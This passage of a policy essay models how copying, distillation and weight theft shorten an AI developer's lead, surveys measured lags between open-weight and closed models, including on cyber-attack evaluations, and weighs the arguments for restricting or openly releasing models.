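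### Who else a broad rule would affect

Nathan Lambert objects that broad rules against distillation would also restrict ordinary research and people who use open models. Universities and small companies routinely train models on other models' answers because hiring experts to write a million solutions costs too much. Work such as Ai2's on Olmo 3 needs no fraudulent accounts, but a law against distillation would prohibit it too.

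Sanctioning a company by adding it to the Entity List would mainly restrict what Americans send to it, so downloading its published weights might remain legal. A cautious university or employer might still forbid researchers to use them, and those who had built on Qwen or Kimi would have to start again with another model.

A narrower rule could target how the copier got access. False identities, resold accounts and deliberate evasion of a ban are easier to define than distillation, and researchers working with open weights don't need any of them. It would still be hard to classify a paying customer who gives his real name, breaks only the clause against training competitors and publishes what he learns. If the Harrigan and Whitesides bill passes, NIST and the companies will have to decide whether to call that an attack.

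## How copying shortens a technological lead

Governments and companies accept the drawbacks of export controls, guarded weights and limits on distillation because they expect these measures to keep a rival behind for longer. A simple model shows how copying shortens a lead and why part of the lead remains.

### A model of the copier's lag

Suppose a leader improves by *g* units a year. The copier obtains a specimen that is already *a* years old and needs *d* years to reproduce it. The leader keeps improving during that time, so when the copy first works, the copier is behind by

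gap = *g*(*a* + *d*).

If the copier also makes progress of his own, at *h* units a year, then *t* years later

gap = *g*(*a* + *d*) + (*g* − *h*)*t*.

Someone who only copies has *h* = 0 and falls back by *g* every year until he gets another specimen.

For the B-29, *a* was close to zero. The bomber first flew in combat in June 1944, and one landed at Vladivostok the next month. The Tu-4 became fully operational in 1949, so *d* was nearly five years. By then the United States was flying the intercontinental B-36 and had tested the jet-powered B-47. In October 1951, Soviet-built MiG-15 jets shot down so many B-29s over Korea that the Americans stopped flying the bombers in daylight, which showed that the Tu-4 was also vulnerable to jet fighters. Tupolev's bureau lagged less with its own design, the Tu-16 jet bomber, which entered service in 1954, about three years after the B-47.

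With stolen weights, *d* almost disappears. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many tests, can serve as the measure. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, so *g* was about 13 points a year. A thief who copies the best model three months after its release and has it running a week later starts

13 × (0.25 + 0.02) = 3.5 points behind.

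Two years later, with no progress of his own and no second theft, he is 29.5 points behind. If he instead steals the newest model every six months, the gap varies between 3.5 and 10 points for as long as he has access. An intruder who stays undetected in a developer's network is therefore much more dangerous to its lead than one who steals a single file and leaves. A developer that discovers a theft late can still protect most of its future lead by cutting off the intruder's access.

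The thief never gets ahead of the leader by stealing, however often he does it, because the gap returns to *g*(*a* + *d*), which is always more than zero. To overtake the leader, he must do better research, so that *h* is greater than *g*. He could still get ahead of everyone else. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Anyone who had stolen it during those months would have had a better model than the public could buy.

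The model treats *h* as independent of copying, but copying affects it. Engineers can learn a great deal from a specimen, as Soviet missile designers did from the Sidewinder, and a stolen AI model could help with research on its successor. Copying can also displace original work, as it did when Stalin cancelled Tupolev's own bomber.

### How far open-weight models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows that the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones grew between open-weight releases. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

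Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, across all days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months. The method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag was six months.

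The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, above GPT-5 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). It came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 but only five months after Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch counts from the last day on which no clearly better model existed, which gives the shorter lag. At 13 points a year, a gap of 8 points corresponds to about seven months. "Four months behind" therefore fairly describes one method's result, but someone planning around it should allow for a longer lag.

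### Lags in cybersecurity

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the lag for a capability that can do direct harm. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

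AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them. It had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

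By October the gap looked no narrower. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give its score in *The Epoch Brief* as 160, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, both from April, and 171 for the two leading models. They add that some scores come from only a few tests.

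The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task a model could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. The best closed models could therefore manage tasks about twice as long as the best open ones.

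### Larger gaps on private tests

Developers can train on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, but they can't easily train on questions that the examiner keeps secret. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on both kinds.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
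| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly private | 79 | 63 | 46 |

In DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as models two months older. On CAISI's full set of tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The secrecy of some tests may not explain the whole difference, because scores near 100 leave little room for a gap, and the private tests also require different skills.

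*How far behind are open models?* looked for the same pattern in 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some of the extra lag on private tests may be an artefact, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly, and because OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, which the study counts as private. The study also speculates that the gap in real work is larger still, since developers optimise their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

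### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI history into eras and conclude that the time open models take to match the first closed model of each era halves from one era to the next. DeepSeek took eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the present era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in six. By contrast, *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and grew afterwards.

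Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which model marks the start of each. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that they prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 beats it on the tests they chose.

A single measure of the lag can easily mislead. In a half-serious forecast from June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the shrinking lag on one popular index until it reached zero on 3 December 2026. He then averaged 18 tests and found that the lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

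### Why the measured lag is not *a* + *d*

The developer of an open-weight model has read published research, designed an architecture, bought chips, run its own reinforcement learning and perhaps distilled a competitor's answers, so the model isn't a copy of a closed one. The measured lag between closed and open-weight models reflects all of this work, and researchers still disagree about how much distillation shortens it.

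Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind at its release. Amazon can buy as many advanced chips as it can pay for and Moonshot can't, so chips alone don't determine the lag. Companies also differ in skill, spending and how good a model they are willing to give away.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Washington tightened its rules on renting chips in Asia while American developers made their models harder to distil, and that China's lag might grow to nine months. If the lag does grow, its length alone won't show which measure worked.

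All these studies also count from public release, so a company that keeps its best model private for six months appears six months less advanced than it is.

### Earlier races between states

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) collects dates for several technologies that states considered strategically important. These are the first two countries for five of them.

| Capability | First | Second |
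|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 |
| Launching a satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 |
| Launching a person into space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 |

The second country was between a few weeks and five years behind the first, while China was 19 years behind with the atomic bomb and 42 years behind with human spaceflight. Only the first row is a clear case of copying. The others mostly show how quickly two determined rivals with similar resources can reach the same goal, so a short lag is not always due to theft.

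Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligent machine could gain lasting dominance before others caught up. He expected globalisation and surveillance to shorten the lags between projects, but thought some minimum would remain because even a rival that can watch the leader closely may need many months to switch to the leader's approach. Stolen weights would remove that delay for one generation of model, because the thief can use the model without adopting the approach that produced it.

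### One rival or many actors

One danger of copying arises between rival states and depends mostly on the size of the technological gap between them. A rival that catches up may start an arms race, or it may prevent the leader from dominating everyone else. Either way, it has a government and a territory, so other states can negotiate with it or threaten retaliation.

The risk of mass harm by a small group depends on whether the group's technology is good enough and how many such groups there are. The size of the technological gap hardly matters. The Tu-4 was good enough to drop an atomic bomb in 1951, though it was years behind the best American bombers.

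Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability has one chance in a thousand of using it in a given year, independently of the others. With *N* holders, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^*N*.

If each holder of a capability independently has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is 0.5 percent with five holders and 63 percent with a thousand. Real actors aren't equally dangerous, and most people would never attempt misuse, so these numbers only illustrate how fast the risk can grow. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear explosion with common materials. Deterrence between governments would have helped little, because a few people among millions would have used the method.

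In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack that only four publicly released closed models had completed before. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it finished all 32 steps of the attack, called The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and contains a deliberate path for the attacker, so the result applies to small, badly protected companies and not to a well-guarded bank. Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models. It failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. Moonshot was due to make the weights available to everyone four days later.

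Attackers with little hardware have to use weaker models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report that puts the overall lag at 4.4 months. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A poor or hurried attacker is therefore more than 4.4 months behind, unless he can rent enough chips to run the largest models.

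### Falling costs widen access

The number of capable actors grows even without copying. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The access effect is that training a model to any fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer can get a better model for the same money.

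Suppose the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every year. A model that costs $160 million today will cost $10 million in four years, so many more companies will be able to afford it. A leader that still spends $160 million at that point will get a model that would cost $2.56 billion today. The leader stays ahead while its earlier capabilities spread to other developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the biggest developers will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first. Those developers should test for such capabilities and share what they learn, and governments should prepare for others to acquire them.

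This is reassuring about the ranking of developers but much less so about mass harm. A leader's better model doesn't reduce what a follower's model can already do. It helps only if the leader can use it for protection, and some attacks are far easier to carry out than to stop. In a given field, there may also be a ceiling beyond which a better model doesn't help an attacker, and once a follower reaches it, the leader's extra performance gives no advantage there. Copying makes matters worse because someone who steals or downloads a model pays none of the training cost and doesn't have to wait for it to fall.

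### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that preventing their spread permanently would require ever more intrusive control, because each year more people can afford to train a given model. She proposes that society use the delay to prepare, for example by fixing software or checking orders for synthetic DNA. This "adaptation buffer" begins when a leading model first shows a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available.

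AISI also describes the cyber lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have similar ones without safeguards. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April 2026 gave some defenders such a window. About six months later, GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, came within five points of Mythos on Epoch's cyber index.

Six months may be enough for the large companies that received Mythos, but many people install updates late, as the victims of WannaCry and the Coruna kit did. Biological defences take even longer. Pfizer and BioNTech were exceptionally fast, and they still needed almost 11 months to get from the published coronavirus genome to a first authorised vaccine.

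The buffer also disappears if someone steals the weights, since *a* + *d* can then be only days. Toner's proposal therefore depends on good security at the leading companies, even though she presents it as an alternative to trying to stop the technology from spreading. Developers could lengthen the buffer by warning defenders when a model first shows an ability in internal tests. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic had Mythos for about 114 days before it released Fable.

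### Restriction and openness

Advocates of tighter restriction want to delay the spread of the most dangerous models for as long as possible. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), argue that some models may soon be too risky to release openly, at least at first, and that developers could give researchers supervised access instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares restricting such models with keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and calls for strict control of both chips and weights. Their case depends heavily on the fact that a developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights.

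Restriction works only if every developer at a given level takes part. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese, and by Raschka's measure it was about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's. If the United States banned open releases, an attacker would download a Chinese model such as Kimi. American researchers and small companies would lose the domestic models, and a few large firms and governments would control more of the technology. A ban looks more useful for a capability that no open model has yet, but only if Chinese developers also hold back, which would take an agreement between rivals.

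Supporters of open models ask how much a release adds to what people can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call this the marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little if people can already find the same explanation with a search engine. In their method, an assessor identifies a specific threat, describes the existing risk and defences, and then shows what the open model changes. Most of the misuse studies they examined had not made this comparison. In July 2024 a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, likewise found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them.

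Openness also has benefits. AISI, which is worried about open cyber models, points out that a hospital or ministry can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, and that no provider can change or withdraw the model. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

Since 2024, it has become harder to defend openness by comparing open models with existing technology. Kimi K3's marginal contribution looks small because four closed models could complete The Last Ones before it did, but UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. The public versions keep those safeguards on, whereas nothing stopped K3 from attempting the attacks.

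Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a large change. If each release makes an attack 10 percent more likely, an assessor could approve ten in a row as small additions, and the attack would end up about 2.6 times as likely. Assessors could avoid this by comparing every release with the risk on one fixed date. They would then have to work out how much of the increase since that date came from open models and how much from closed ones, stolen tools and better-trained criminals.
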